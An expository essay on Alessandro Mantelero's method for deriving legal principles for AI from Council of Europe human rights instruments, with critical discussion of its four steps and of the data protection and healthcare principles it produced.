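# Alessandro Mantelero's method for deriving AI principles from human rights law

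## Why Mantelero starts from human rights law

Mantelero's method derives legal principles for artificial intelligence (AI) from existing human rights law. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, proposed it in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework* (2020), a chapter of the *European Yearbook on Human Rights 2020* (Intersentia, pages 477 to 502). He also proposed it in a report for CAHAI, the committee that the Council of Europe set up in September 2019 to study a legal framework for AI. The method has four steps: collecting the legal texts that govern a field, extracting their main principles, restating each principle as a requirement on AI, and comparing fields to find the principles they share. In the chapter, he applied it to data protection and healthcare.

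Mantelero knew these texts through his advisory work. A short biography, *Mr Alessandro Mantelero*, lists the Council of Europe among the bodies he advised, from 2016 to 2022, along with the United Nations and the European Commission. In 2019 he also wrote a report on AI and data protection for the committee responsible for the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. His method draws its principles partly from that committee's January 2019 guidelines on AI.

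### The legal background

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU state is also a member. In 2020 it had 47 member states and the EU had 27. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in every member state, such as the GDPR, its data protection regulation. The Council of Europe instead drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to accept them. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a person can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights.

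Lawyers call a treaty of this kind a binding instrument. A non-binding instrument, or soft law, is a recommendation, guideline or declaration that an official body issues as guidance, without creating a legal obligation. On Mantelero's account, the two have come to depend on each other. AI developed faster than states could negotiate treaties about it, so rule makers reinterpreted existing treaties and issued soft law to explain what their general principles mean for AI. The soft law draws authority from the treaties and adds detail to them. However, most of the AI-specific content is in the soft law, which nobody can enforce directly.

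Two Council of Europe treaties matter most here. Convention 108, of 1981, governs the automatic processing of personal data. In May 2018 the Council adopted a protocol to modernise it, and the amended text is called Convention 108+. Lottie Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, identifies two of its provisions that bear on AI. Article 5 requires that processing be proportionate to a legitimate purpose and strike a fair balance between the interests and rights at stake. Article 10 obliges states to require data controllers to assess the likely impact on people's rights before processing begins. Mantelero counts Convention 108+ among the binding instruments, but in 2020 only the older text was in force, and the protocol had still not entered into force when Lane wrote.

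The Oviedo Convention of April 1997 governs the application of biology and medicine to human beings. Mantelero describes it as the only binding multilateral instrument devoted entirely to biomedicine. It covers equitable access to healthcare, professional standards, treatment of people who cannot consent, research on human subjects, the right to know (or not to know) about one's own health, and public debate on new developments. Two later recommendations supplement it, on research with human biological materials (2016) and on health data (2019). The convention predates current AI, and Mantelero values it more for the general principles he can draw from it than for its medical safeguards. One of these principles is the primacy of the human being, which is only implicit in the data protection treaties.

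### The turn to ethics

The European debate that Mantelero joined had begun with ethics. He credits the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, with being the first body to turn to ethics. According to EDPS (2018), the initiative started with an opinion in September 2015, and the Supervisor then appointed six outside experts to an Ethics Advisory Group. In *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), the group gave a fairly technical reason for looking beyond the law. Data protection rules require an organisation to fix a purpose, collect only the data needed for it, and limit how long it keeps them. But organisations doing large-scale data analysis often collect whatever data they can and find a purpose afterwards. The rules had also become so complicated that authorities and companies risked losing sight of what they were for. The group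 wrote that ethics "allows this return to the spirit of the law".

Mantelero quotes that line as a sign of the ethical turn. But the group is a poor example of ethics as a rival to legal rules, because it also denied that its work superseded or supplemented the law and refused to draw up an ethical checklist.

A better candidate came from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group published a draft in December, received more than 500 comments, and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. These cover human control, safety and reliability, privacy and data handling, openness about how the system works, fairness and non-discrimination, the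 good of society and the environment, and responsibility for the results.

Compliance with *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* was voluntary, and according to its published summary, the framework does not explicitly deal with the "lawful" component of trustworthy AI. Meanwhile, private companies wrote their own ethical codes and set up ethics boards.

Critics used the term "ethics-washing" for adopting ethical principles in order to keep binding rules away. Mantelero takes the term from Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), which calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He also criticized the European Commission, which had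 announced that it would base its guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply implement the Charter, since nobody can claim rights in court once they become guidelines. The Commission threatened to legislate but did not specify when, so in Wagner's view the guidelines would become binding only if companies violated them often and publicly enough.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the expert group. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them, in slides from March 2019 (Metzinger, 2019). AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of defining things nobody should do with AI in Europe, but the published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. The Business & Human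 Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* quotes an op-ed in which Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on unsuccessful proposals for the text, shared his disappointment.

Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, thought much of this criticism unfair. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, she pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that expert groups cannot make law, and that plenty of EU law already applied to AI. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on human lives. Later events partly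 supported her view. Some participants may have hoped the guidelines would prevent legislation, but in April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding AI Act, which Lane reads as building on the guidelines.

### The case against ethics as the foundation

Mantelero's main complaint about the ethical debate is that people confused ethical principles with fundamental rights, or renamed principles that human rights law already contained. He also mentions ethics-washing as a danger, but does not rest his case on it. Smuha's own account partly supports his main complaint. Commenters objected that the draft guidelines mixed ethics and law, and the group had to appoint a small legal task force to separate them. Even the final version lists privacy and non-discrimination as requirements of trustworthy AI, though both are long-standing legal rights.

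Renaming a legal right can weaken the protection it gives, even when everyone involved means well. Someone with a legal right to non-discrimination has a claim against somebody and a court in which to bring it, whereas a voluntary guideline on fairness provides neither.

Mantelero adds that a purely ethical approach has no agreed starting point, because ethical theories differ and the AI debate has under-represented non-Western ones. He writes that only a human rights-centred approach offers shared values, existing rules for particular sectors, and the case law of regional courts. He makes this comparison in two sentences of the chapter and cites his 2018 article for the rest. Some parts of the comparison are stronger than others.

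The point about courts and existing rules seems right. Lane favours human rights over ethics for similar reasons: states have agreed the standards internationally, and the law provides guidance on balancing rights against each other and requires accountability and remedies. An ethical code may contain good principles but have no procedure for settling disputes about them.

The argument from shared values is weaker. Smuha, who also sees human rights as a promising common language, notes that states do not enforce them universally or equally. Much of Mantelero's own material comes from the Council of Europe, a regional body, so it does little to add the non-Western perspectives he regrets are missing. The argument also does not clearly distinguish his approach from that of the EU's expert group, which, as Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* observes, responded to the lack of ethical consensus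 by founding its principles on human rights. Ethical diversity is therefore a stronger objection to free-standing company codes than to the EU guidelines. Mantelero's remaining objection to the guidelines is mostly about their legal status, because he wants principles that can go into binding law.

Mantelero gives ethics a complementary role in a strategy centred on human rights. A system that predicts people's behaviour may comply with every applicable law and still raise questions about the distribution of power, inclusion, equality, or whether a society should let technology determine its direction. He credits the ethical debate with raising such questions. He saw institutions moving in the same direction as his strategy. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reports that in May 2019, less than six weeks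 after the guidelines appeared, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.

Although he favors a human rights approach, Mantelero also warns that discussion of human rights can shrink to broad policy statements or to repeating general words such as "non-discrimination", "transparency" and "solidarity". A declaration that AI must respect human rights gives an engineer or a judge very little guidance. If this is all that human rights law can offer, it has no great advantage over an ethical code.

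### Is human rights law certain enough?

Lane's study, which covers the field at large rather than Mantelero's method, suggests that the problem goes beyond imprecise language. Her subject is legal certainty, meaning whether people can know what the law requires of them, and she argues that with AI they often cannot. Victims need to know when they have a claim and where to bring it. States need to know where their duties end when a public office uses a private company's system. Companies need to know which standards to follow in their daily work.

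Lane compared 99 initiatives, ranging from legislation to company codes, that dated from before June 2022 and were available in English. At that time no human rights treaty mentioned AI, and no international court had ruled on it. National courts had decided a few cases, but the ones she cites were mainly about privacy. Almost all the binding instruments also dealt with privacy and data protection, and the main exception, the EU's AI Act, was still a proposal. Rights to food, education, health and a healthy environment had received far less attention, though AI can affect them too.

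Companies are the harder problem, because they build most AI systems but human rights treaties bind states. Treaties apply to companies only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from harm by others, and Lane found that international decisions applying this duty rarely specify what the company should have done. Under the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every business should commit to respecting human rights, identify and prevent harm (known as due diligence), and remedy the harm it causes. But these principles are soft law, and because they cover all businesses, they offer little that is specific to AI.

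Lane's finding that some ethics documents give more detail than human rights law about how to achieve transparency and accountability is especially awkward for Mantelero. These documents describe, for example, audits, explainable models and assigning responsibility to particular people. At the regional level, she found ethics-based instruments clearer than human rights-based ones about what each party should do. Lane still concludes that human rights should lead, but she gives ethics a more practical role than Mantelero does. She thinks it can supply working detail that the law lacks, as well as raise questions that the law leaves open.

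Her count is now more than four years old. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, and the Council of Europe opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. But the gaps were at least as wide in 2020, when Mantelero was writing. He was aware of them, and writes that the principles in existing treaties cannot apply to AI in their current form.

His remedy is contextualisation, the third of the four steps. The lawyer keeps the principle and works out what it requires when AI is involved, drawing on soft law that has already begun to do this. Transparency, for example, becomes a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and to obtain, on request, the reasoning behind a decision it helped to produce. This partly meets Lane's demand for rules that people can follow. It also helps with the problem of companies, since many of the restated principles apply directly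 to developers, manufacturers and service providers, including one that they should assess and document possible harm to human rights from the design stage onwards.

Still, these are proposals for future law. Until a state enacts them, a company that ignores them breaks no new rule, and the person harmed gains no new remedy. Some of the wording is also less precise than Lane would want. AI applications should allow "meaningful" human control, for example, and a court would have to decide what that means. Beyond privacy, Mantelero's trial covers health but not food, education or the environment. Where treaties cover an area only in part, he proposes to check whether the principles found elsewhere can extend to it or whether it needs new ones. Any new ones would have to be written, since contextualisation refines principles that the law already contains.

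## How to carry out the four steps

Mantelero's four steps are mapping, identification of key principles, contextualisation and harmonisation, in that order. Someone has to find the legal texts (mapping) and decide which principles they contain (identification) before a lawyer can restate a principle for AI (contextualisation). *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, Mantelero's 2020 report for CAHAI, merges mapping and identification into one stage, but the work is the same.

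Transparency makes a good test case. Almost everyone is in favour of it, but, as Mantelero notes, people interpret it in several different ways.

### Mapping

The lawyer starts with a field, such as data protection, and collects the treaties that govern it and the soft law that explains or applies them. In the CAHAI report, Mantelero sets out the results in a table, with rows for the binding instruments, the relevant uses of AI, the related non-binding instruments, and the principles they contain. For data protection, the binding instruments are Convention 108+ and the Convention on Cybercrime, and the uses of AI include profiling and decision-making systems.

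The main choice is which soft law to admit, since most of the AI-specific content will come from it. In the chapter, Mantelero admits only documents from international and intergovernmental organisations, plus a 2018 declaration by the world's data protection commissioners, included because treaties give such authorities a role. In the CAHAI report, he describes the non-binding texts as implementing the binding ones, and sets ethical guidelines aside. His own list doesn't quite fit this description. The AI Recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not implement a Council of Europe treaty. The commissioners' declaration has "ethics" in its title, and so does a preliminary study by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. He defends including the study on the grounds that its stated purpose covers technical and legal questions. These documents may all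 be useful, but including them makes the line between law and ethics less sharp than the method suggests.

Another danger is that lawyers will find support in their own earlier work. According to CR International's *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data* (2017), Mantelero prepared the 2017 big data guidelines that he later mapped. When a committee of states adopted them, two of its 50 voting members, Germany and Ireland, objected and three others abstained. The Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* also quotes one of his reports when it presents the 2019 guidelines. This is not improper, because the committee adopted both texts. But if several documents share an author, counting them exaggerates how many people independently reached the same view.

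For transparency, the map begins with two articles of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 +* (2018). Article 8 requires a data controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, to tell people who it is, its purposes and legal basis, what kinds of data it processes, who receives them, and how people can exercise their rights. It must also tell them anything else needed for fair and transparent processing. Article 9 entitles people to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them. Neither article mentions AI. Article 11 lets states make exceptions to both by law, for example for national security or criminal investigations, if the exceptions are necessary and proportionate.

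According to the explanatory report to *Convention 108+*, the Article 9 right to know the reasoning behind data processing also covers the consequences of that reasoning. The report is not part of the treaty's text, but the Council of Europe treats it as part of the context for interpreting the treaty's terms. Someone mapping the instruments carefully would record it separately from both the treaty and ordinary soft law.

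### Fields or rights?

Mantelero chooses to map by field, starting with a sector's legal instruments and asking whether they can deal with AI in that sector. A lawyer taking a rights-focused approach would instead start with a right, such as privacy or freedom of expression, and ask how AI might affect people's exercise of it in any setting.

Mantelero starts from existing treaties because they already define what rights mean in particular sectors. Someone who starts from an abstract right to privacy may draft AI rules that overlap with Convention 108+ or overlook its detail. Starting from existing rules should also make it easier to fit new ones with them. Overlap is a real concern for a committee planning another treaty. At a CAHAI meeting, according to the Council of Europe, Russia brought up the risk of duplicating Conventions 108 and 108+.

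Mantelero overstates the case when he writes that existing international instruments are "sector-specific and not rights-based". The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights, both set out rights one by one. He relies on both in the CAHAI report when he discusses justice, a field without a treaty of its own. His description is much more accurate for data protection and biomedicine, the two fields he chose for the chapter.

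Mantelero cites two studies from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society as examples of the rights-focused approach: Raso and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018) and Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He describes this approach as considering each right independently and in the abstract. Judging by its subtitle, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* maps consensus among ethical and rights-based approaches, so it may have more in common with his own mapping than he suggests.

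The best argument for starting from rights is that it leaves fewer gaps. A lawyer who works by field naturally begins where there are many texts, and so risks repeating the imbalance Lane found, with much about privacy and little about food or education. Someone going through a list of rights would at least notice that education had no entry. Starting from rights also suits AI systems that don't belong to one field, such as a recruitment tool that can affect privacy, equality and access to work at once. A rejected applicant will want to know which rights the employer violated, whatever sector the rules come from.

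The two approaches are compatible. After mapping the fields, a lawyer could go through the rights in the main human rights treaties and check which ones have no corresponding AI principle. This would keep the drafting advantage of Mantelero's method and reduce the risk of missing a right. Mantelero doesn't propose this check, but he comes close in the CAHAI report, where he writes that high-level guidance should come from general human rights charters.

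### Identifying the principles

The lawyer now reads the collected texts for norms general enough to apply beyond their original setting and produces a short list of principles. Mantelero gives little instruction on how to do this. He says he concentrated on the provisions most relevant to AI, and then presents his list.

His two publications show how much this leaves to judgement. For data protection, both draw on the same seven non-binding documents, but the CAHAI report has seventeen headings and the chapter has nine. Much of the difference comes from grouping. For example, the report separates human control and human oversight, while the chapter combines them. But the report also includes a right to object to AI systems that influence people's opinions and personal development, which is missing from the chapter's principles. Two lawyers applying the method to the same texts could therefore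 produce different lists.

Counting how often survey respondents mention a principle is useful for spotting omissions, but it is less objective than it might seem because it mostly measures what they had in mind when they filled in the form. In February 2020, Council of Europe departments answered a survey for the CAHAI report, and Mantelero grouped their answers by frequency. Non-discrimination came first with 15 mentions, and transparency had nine. He warned that the categories overlapped and that some departments had answered in more detail than others.

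Transparency is an easy case at this stage because the word is already in the title of Article 8. Mantelero calls the principle "transparency and intelligibility", adding that people should be able to understand what an organisation tells them.

### Contextualisation

To restate the principle, the lawyer needs to know what AI changes. Mantelero points out that many algorithms are hard to explain because they are complex, change over time, or do not behave deterministically. A right to an explanation helps individuals who face a particular decision, but does little about the use of AI on whole groups.

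Mantelero draws on soft law that includes the OECD Recommendation. In his summary, it calls for people to know when they are interacting with AI and to have plain information about the factors and logic behind a result, so that they can challenge the result. The table compares the treaty with the 2019 guidelines and with his own restatement.

| | Convention 108+ | 2019 guidelines on AI | Restated principle |
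|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People whose personal data an organisation processes | The same people | Every individual |
| Notice of AI | No express duty | People should know if they are interacting with an AI application | People must know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and have clear information on its purpose and effects |
| Reasoning | A right to learn it on request, when the results are applied to the person | A right to information about it, including its consequences | A right to learn it on request, for any AI-based decision process whose results are applied to the person |

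The right to know the reasoning stays close to Article 9, but no longer depends on personal data. The right to notice departs further from the treaty's text. Article 8 arguably covers it, because controllers must provide any other information necessary for fair and transparent processing, but a state could dispute that interpretation. The restated principle also omits the exceptions in Article 11, and police forces and security services are among the bodies most likely to rely on them.

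Contextualisation can fail by doing too little, leaving "transparency" as a slogan, or by adding duties that are not acknowledged as new. Small changes of wording can also add duties in this way. The 2019 guidelines say that participatory risk assessment "should be encouraged", but Mantelero writes in the CAHAI report that it "shall be developed".

### Harmonisation

In the last step, the lawyer compares the restated principles from different fields. Those that match become candidates for general AI rules, and the rest remain as rules for their own sectors. It is hard to decide how similar two principles must be to count as a match. If the standard is too loose, nearly everything matches but the shared principle gives developers very little guidance, while too strict a standard may leave almost no shared principles.

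Mantelero matches transparency in data protection with the right to information in health law. Both help people make their own decisions about what others do to their bodies or their data, but they concern different information. The health right, in Article 10 of the Oviedo Convention, is about a patient's own health, and includes respect for a wish not to know. A hospital could tell a patient everything about her condition without mentioning that an AI system had helped to diagnose it. It is also hard to see what AI transparency would have in common with a patient's wish not to hear a diagnosis.

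Mantelero is more cautious in the CAHAI report, which also covers democracy and justice. He found that transparency meant different things in different fields, and that it might need limits in crime prevention. He concluded that only partial harmonisation was possible, and recommended combining general provisions with specific ones for each sector. This seems better than a single transparency rule for hospitals, elections and the police.

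### Finding and filling the gaps

Mantelero includes gap analysis, the search for AI problems that existing instruments don't address, in the initial study of the law rather than as one of the four numbered steps. A lawyer has to return to it after contextualisation, because only then is it clear how far the restated principles address those problems.

The Council of Europe survey asked each department to list missing principles and issues. Mantelero reports that the missing items for biomedicine include explainability, human oversight, the precautionary principle, and liability for AI-based decisions. The lawyer can borrow the first three from data protection soft law. Liability is harder because data protection offers a general principle that people remain accountable for what their AI systems do, but this doesn't settle who should compensate a patient after a wrong diagnosis.

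Mantelero prefers to fill gaps by borrowing where that works. For example, medical AI can produce biased results if its training data leave out smaller populations, so he applies data protection guidance on data quality and extends it to non-personal data. But he does not claim that borrowing fills every gap. When an AI system is too opaque for patients to give meaningful consent, he thinks newer forms of consent would solve only part of the problem.

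If a field has no treaty of its own, the lawyer uses general human rights treaties and any relevant soft law, and should expect less detailed principles. Sometimes these have no specific provision either, and the lawyer has to extend a related principle. For AI-driven political propaganda, Mantelero takes a principle from a non-binding recommendation, that public authorities should not interfere with the media to influence elections, and extends it to AI systems that spread false information. If no existing principle can be extended to cover the field, he requires any new one to be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives no procedure for choosing it.

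Gap analysis is also easy to rush. According to the Council of Europe, the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel said at a CAHAI meeting that the legal gap analysis was unclear and needed to be more thorough. They were commenting on the analysis before the committee, not on Mantelero's report in particular. Anyone using his method could avoid the same complaint by stating, for each problem, which texts they checked and why those texts fall short.

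### Is the method deductive?

Mantelero calls his method "necessarily deductive", and in the CAHAI report he also calls it top-down. In a deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Part of his reasoning has this form. He assumes that the general principles of human rights instruments should underpin all human activities. Developing AI is a human activity, so the principles should underpin it too.

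But this conclusion gives a lawmaker little guidance, and most of the work in the four steps is of a different kind. Deriving a shared principle from rules in several sectors requires generalisation, while applying data protection guidance to medical AI, or an election principle to automated propaganda, requires reasoning by analogy. Contextualisation also requires choices that the principle leaves open. For example, under Mantelero's restatement, people are told about AI automatically but given the reasoning only on request, an arrangement that the idea of transparency doesn't require.

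Mantelero may use "deductive" to mean only that he derives the principles from existing texts, since he goes on to speak of "extracting" them. But the word suggests more certainty than the method can provide. A government could accept every article of Convention 108+ and still, without contradicting itself, refuse to make companies announce that they are using AI.

Mantelero has a good reply available, because he is making a proposal to lawmakers, not describing what the law already requires. He says he aims to provide guidelines for a future legal framework. A legislature can go further than existing treaties, so a proposed duty does not have to follow from them. The duty only needs to fit with existing law and have good reasons behind it. Generalisation and analogy are respectable ways to draft such a proposal.

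This reply seems right, but it weakens one attraction of starting from human rights law, which is that states have already agreed to it. In the treaty that contains Article 9, states agreed to a right to learn the reasoning but not to an express duty to disclose the use of AI, so that duty has to be justified on its merits. Mantelero's reason for it is that people need to know about an AI system before they can challenge what it does to them.

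Lawmakers need to know where each part of a restated principle comes from. Mantelero's footnotes show some of this, but the footnote for the right to notice cites Article 8 and several non-binding documents without showing which part of the right each one supports. A lawyer applying the method could easily improve on this by marking each clause as treaty law, soft law or a new proposal.

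## What the method produced for data protection and healthcare

AI affects too many areas of law for one chapter to cover, so Mantelero tried the method on two, data protection and healthcare. He thought that AI already had marked effects on people in both. Much medical AI also runs on personal data, and several treaty provisions concern both fields. Both bodies of law protect self-determination, a person's power to decide what others may do to their body or with their information. Opaque AI weakens that power because it is hard to give real consent to something that nobody can explain.

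### The data protection principles

Mantelero found nine principles in data protection law. A "yes" in the third column of the table means that a treaty supports the underlying principle, not that any state has accepted the requirement in the last column.

| Principle | Main sources | Treaty support? | What it asks of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Convention 108+ (preamble, on dignity); 2019 AI guidelines | By implication | Systems must serve humanity and respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
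| Human control and oversight | Convention 108+; 2019 AI guidelines | In part | Humans keep meaningful control, and nobody faces a significant, fully automated decision without a chance to give their views |
| Participation and democratic oversight | 2019 AI guidelines; commissioners' declaration; UNESCO study | No | Affected groups take part in risk assessment, and governments report on AI in policing, intelligence and security |
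| Transparency and intelligibility | Convention 108+, Articles 8 and 9; soft law | In part | People know when they are dealing with AI and can ask for its reasoning |
| Precaution and risk management | Convention 108+; 2019 AI guidelines; OECD Recommendation | For risk assessment, not precaution | Developers take precautions where risks are unknown, and otherwise assess, document and reduce them |
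| Accountability | Convention 108+, Article 10; OECD Recommendation | Yes | Automation does not release developers, providers, owners or managers from responsibility |
| Data minimisation and quality | Convention 108+, Article 5; 2019 AI guidelines | Yes | Developers avoid bias, cut unnecessary data and monitor accuracy |
| Role of experts | 2019 AI guidelines; commissioners' declaration | No | Developers consult independent committees and academics |
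| Algorithm vigilance | 2019 AI guidelines; OECD Recommendation; commissioners' declaration | No | Developers and authorities watch systems throughout their life and react quickly to harm |

The principles on participation, experts and algorithm vigilance rest entirely on non-binding texts. Mantelero models algorithm vigilance on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, which can reveal side effects that the trials missed. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught, in less than a day, to produce racist messages. The example comes from his report behind the 2019 AI guidelines, which appears with them in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019).

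The analogy with medicines is a good one, because AI systems are also used in situations that their developers did not test. But a drug regulator can order a dangerous medicine off the market, and Mantelero's principle includes no similar power over AI systems. In it, he asks developers to keep assessing and documenting the effects of their systems, and encourages supervisory authorities to cooperate.

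### Human control

Mantelero asks that AI applications allow "meaningful" human control over their effects on individuals and society. He traces the adjective to the debate about autonomous weapons, where Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, defended it in a paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. Moyes preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it is general and does not depend on context, and to "effective" or "sufficient" because it comes from an overarching principle rather than a desired outcome. He also thought it suggested human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic.

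These are good reasons for choosing a word that diplomats can agree on, but weaker reasons for putting it in a rule that a bank or hospital has to follow, because Moyes chose it partly for its breadth. The same footnote contains a more usable test. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities, through the Article 29 Working Party, said that human oversight of an automated decision must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Mantelero would have done better to put this test in the principle itself.

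In his 2019 report, Mantelero argues that human decision-makers must stay free to depart from what an AI system recommends. The mere presence of a human is not enough, because calculations look objective and an employee low in the hierarchy may hesitate to overrule them, especially if she could face sanctions for doing so.

The restated principle also changes who has control, and Mantelero does not comment on the change. The 2019 guidelines call for meaningful control by data subjects, the people whose data a system processes. The chapter calls instead for control by "human beings", who could be the company's own staff. The new wording has the advantage of covering systems that use no personal data. But people affected by the system lose their claim to control it, and keep only the right to have their views considered before a fully automated decision.

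### Precaution and risk assessment

Mantelero treats precaution and risk assessment as alternatives. When developers can attach probabilities to the possible harms, they face a risk, and should assess and reduce it from the design stage. When the probabilities are unknown, developers face uncertainty, and should take a precautionary approach instead. He takes the idea that the two concepts exclude each other from Sven Ove Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk*.

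Mantelero wants developers to consider, when they assess risk, whether someone could re-identify people from anonymous data and whether a model suits the setting where they use it. His 2019 report mentions PredPol, an algorithm originally designed to predict earthquakes and later used by police to identify crime hotspots.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty is clear in theory but would be hard to apply. Developers have to investigate a system before they can tell whether its risks are measurable, so some risk analysis has to come first. Many systems will also involve both risk and uncertainty. The makers of a diagnostic tool may know its error rate precisely but have no idea how ten years of reliance on it will affect doctors' skills. Mantelero also does not specify what a developer must do once precaution applies, which could be anything from running a small trial to abandoning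 the product.

His sources don't support such a sharp separation either. Under the paragraph of the 2019 guidelines that he cites for precaution, developers should assess possible harm and then adopt "a precautionary approach based on appropriate risk prevention and mitigation measures", which makes precaution a way of managing risk. Under the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017), which deal with big data, states should instead take a precautionary approach when they regulate, and data controllers should assess the risks of what they do. This division seems more workable, because a legislature can decide that a technology is too poorly understood to allow, whereas a company has an interest in finding that its risks are known.

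### The health principles

Mantelero acknowledges that health law offers less than data protection law, because data is a core component of AI while medicine is only one of many sectors that use AI. Most of his nine health principles come from the Oviedo Convention. He also draws on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that includes a right to health, and on UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which is not binding.

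| Principle | Main sources | Treaty support? | What it asks of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | Oviedo Convention, Article 2 | Yes | Better performance and efficiency cannot override people's interests and welfare |
| Equitable access | Oviedo Convention, Article 3 | Yes | Vulnerable people and minorities share in the benefits of AI |
| Acceptability | UN Covenant, Article 12, as a UN committee interpreted it in 2000 | Yes, but the detail is in the interpretation | AI development takes account of ethics and culture |
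| Beneficence | UNESCO bioethics declaration, Article 4; Oviedo Convention, Article 6 | By analogy | The patient's best interest is the main criterion where opacity limits consent |
| Private life and right to information | Oviedo Convention, Article 10 | Yes | Patients can learn about their health or choose not to, unless their not knowing seriously endangers others |
| Professional standards | Oviedo Convention, Article 4 | Yes | Each profession involved in developing AI meets its own current standards |
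| Non-discrimination | Oviedo Convention, Article 11; UNESCO bioethics declaration, Article 11 | Yes | Nobody discriminates on the basis of predictions about future health |
| Role of experts | Oviedo Convention, Article 16 | Yes | Independent committees from several disciplines assess AI applications |
| Public debate | Oviedo Convention, Article 28 | Yes | The public has a say on the fundamental questions that AI raises |

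The healthcare principles have firmer support in treaties than the data protection ones, but the treaties are about doctors, patients and researchers. Mantelero has to work out how the principles apply to AI largely by himself, and sometimes he barely does. For example, he calls acceptability "a key factor in AI development" but states no requirement that a developer could meet or violate.

The selection also varied for healthcare. In the CAHAI report, Mantelero names eight areas in which the Council of Europe has contributed to medical law, only five of which are among the chapter's nine.

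### Beneficence when consent is weak

Doctors have a duty to act for the patient's good, called beneficence. Modern medicine usually also requires the patient's consent, which assumes that the patient can understand the proposed treatment. Mantelero argues that when an AI-based treatment is too complex or opaque for the patient to understand, consent cannot be the only basis for going ahead, and the patient's best interest should be the main criterion.

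Mantelero draws his legal support mostly from rules about people who cannot decide for themselves. Article 6 of the Oviedo Convention allows an intervention on someone without the capacity to consent only for that person's direct benefit. He also cites the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, who wrote that beneficence should protect people who lack autonomy.

A competent adult facing an opaque system is in a different position. She may not understand how it works, but she can understand that nobody fully does, ask how often it makes mistakes, and refuse. If the best interest replaced her consent, she would lose this choice because of a defect in the technology. Her doctor may also understand the system no better than she does, and so may be unable to judge well what is best for her. The principle is much more attractive as an addition to consent, so that an opaque treatment needs both the patient's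 agreement and good evidence that it will help her. Mantelero's statement that consent cannot be the "exclusive" basis fits this reading, but calling the best interest the "main" criterion leaves room for reading it as a replacement for consent.

### What health law leaves open

Mantelero lists four problems that his health principles solve only in part or not at all. The first concerns AI systems that support medical decisions, such as those that detect cancer in images or combine medical records with data on air and housing quality. Their data may be unreliable as well as unrepresentative. He cites research by Kadija Ferryman and Mikaela Pitcan, who point out that hospitals may keep records for billing rather than research, and that a label such as "sepsis" can cover very different conditions. For this problem, he borrows the data protection guidance on data quality.

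Mantelero finds two newer forms of consent, broad and dynamic, only partly helpful for self-determination. Under broad consent, people agree to whole areas of research because the exact purpose is not yet known. Dynamic consent gives them an interface for managing their choices over time. Both were designed for research, so they do little for a patient whose doctor wants to act on an opaque diagnosis.

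Mantelero offers no principle for the doctor-patient relationship. Doctors may rely on AI too much and lose skills, and some of what they know may be impossible to record as data. Systems may also learn the habits of the hospitals that supplied their training data. He recommends only that someone evaluate these effects carefully before adoption.

The fourth problem is risk management. An EU directive sorted medical devices by risk. Manufacturers could assess the safest devices themselves, an outside body had to check riskier ones, and the riskiest needed authorisation before sale. Mantelero suggests a similar system for AI in general, focused on human rights. He admits that AI is so varied that lawmakers would need either several classifications or general criteria for assessing risk. This may be the most practical idea in the health part of the chapter, and the EU's AI Act later sorted systems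 by risk too. But it comes from EU product law, not from the human rights instruments he set out to map.

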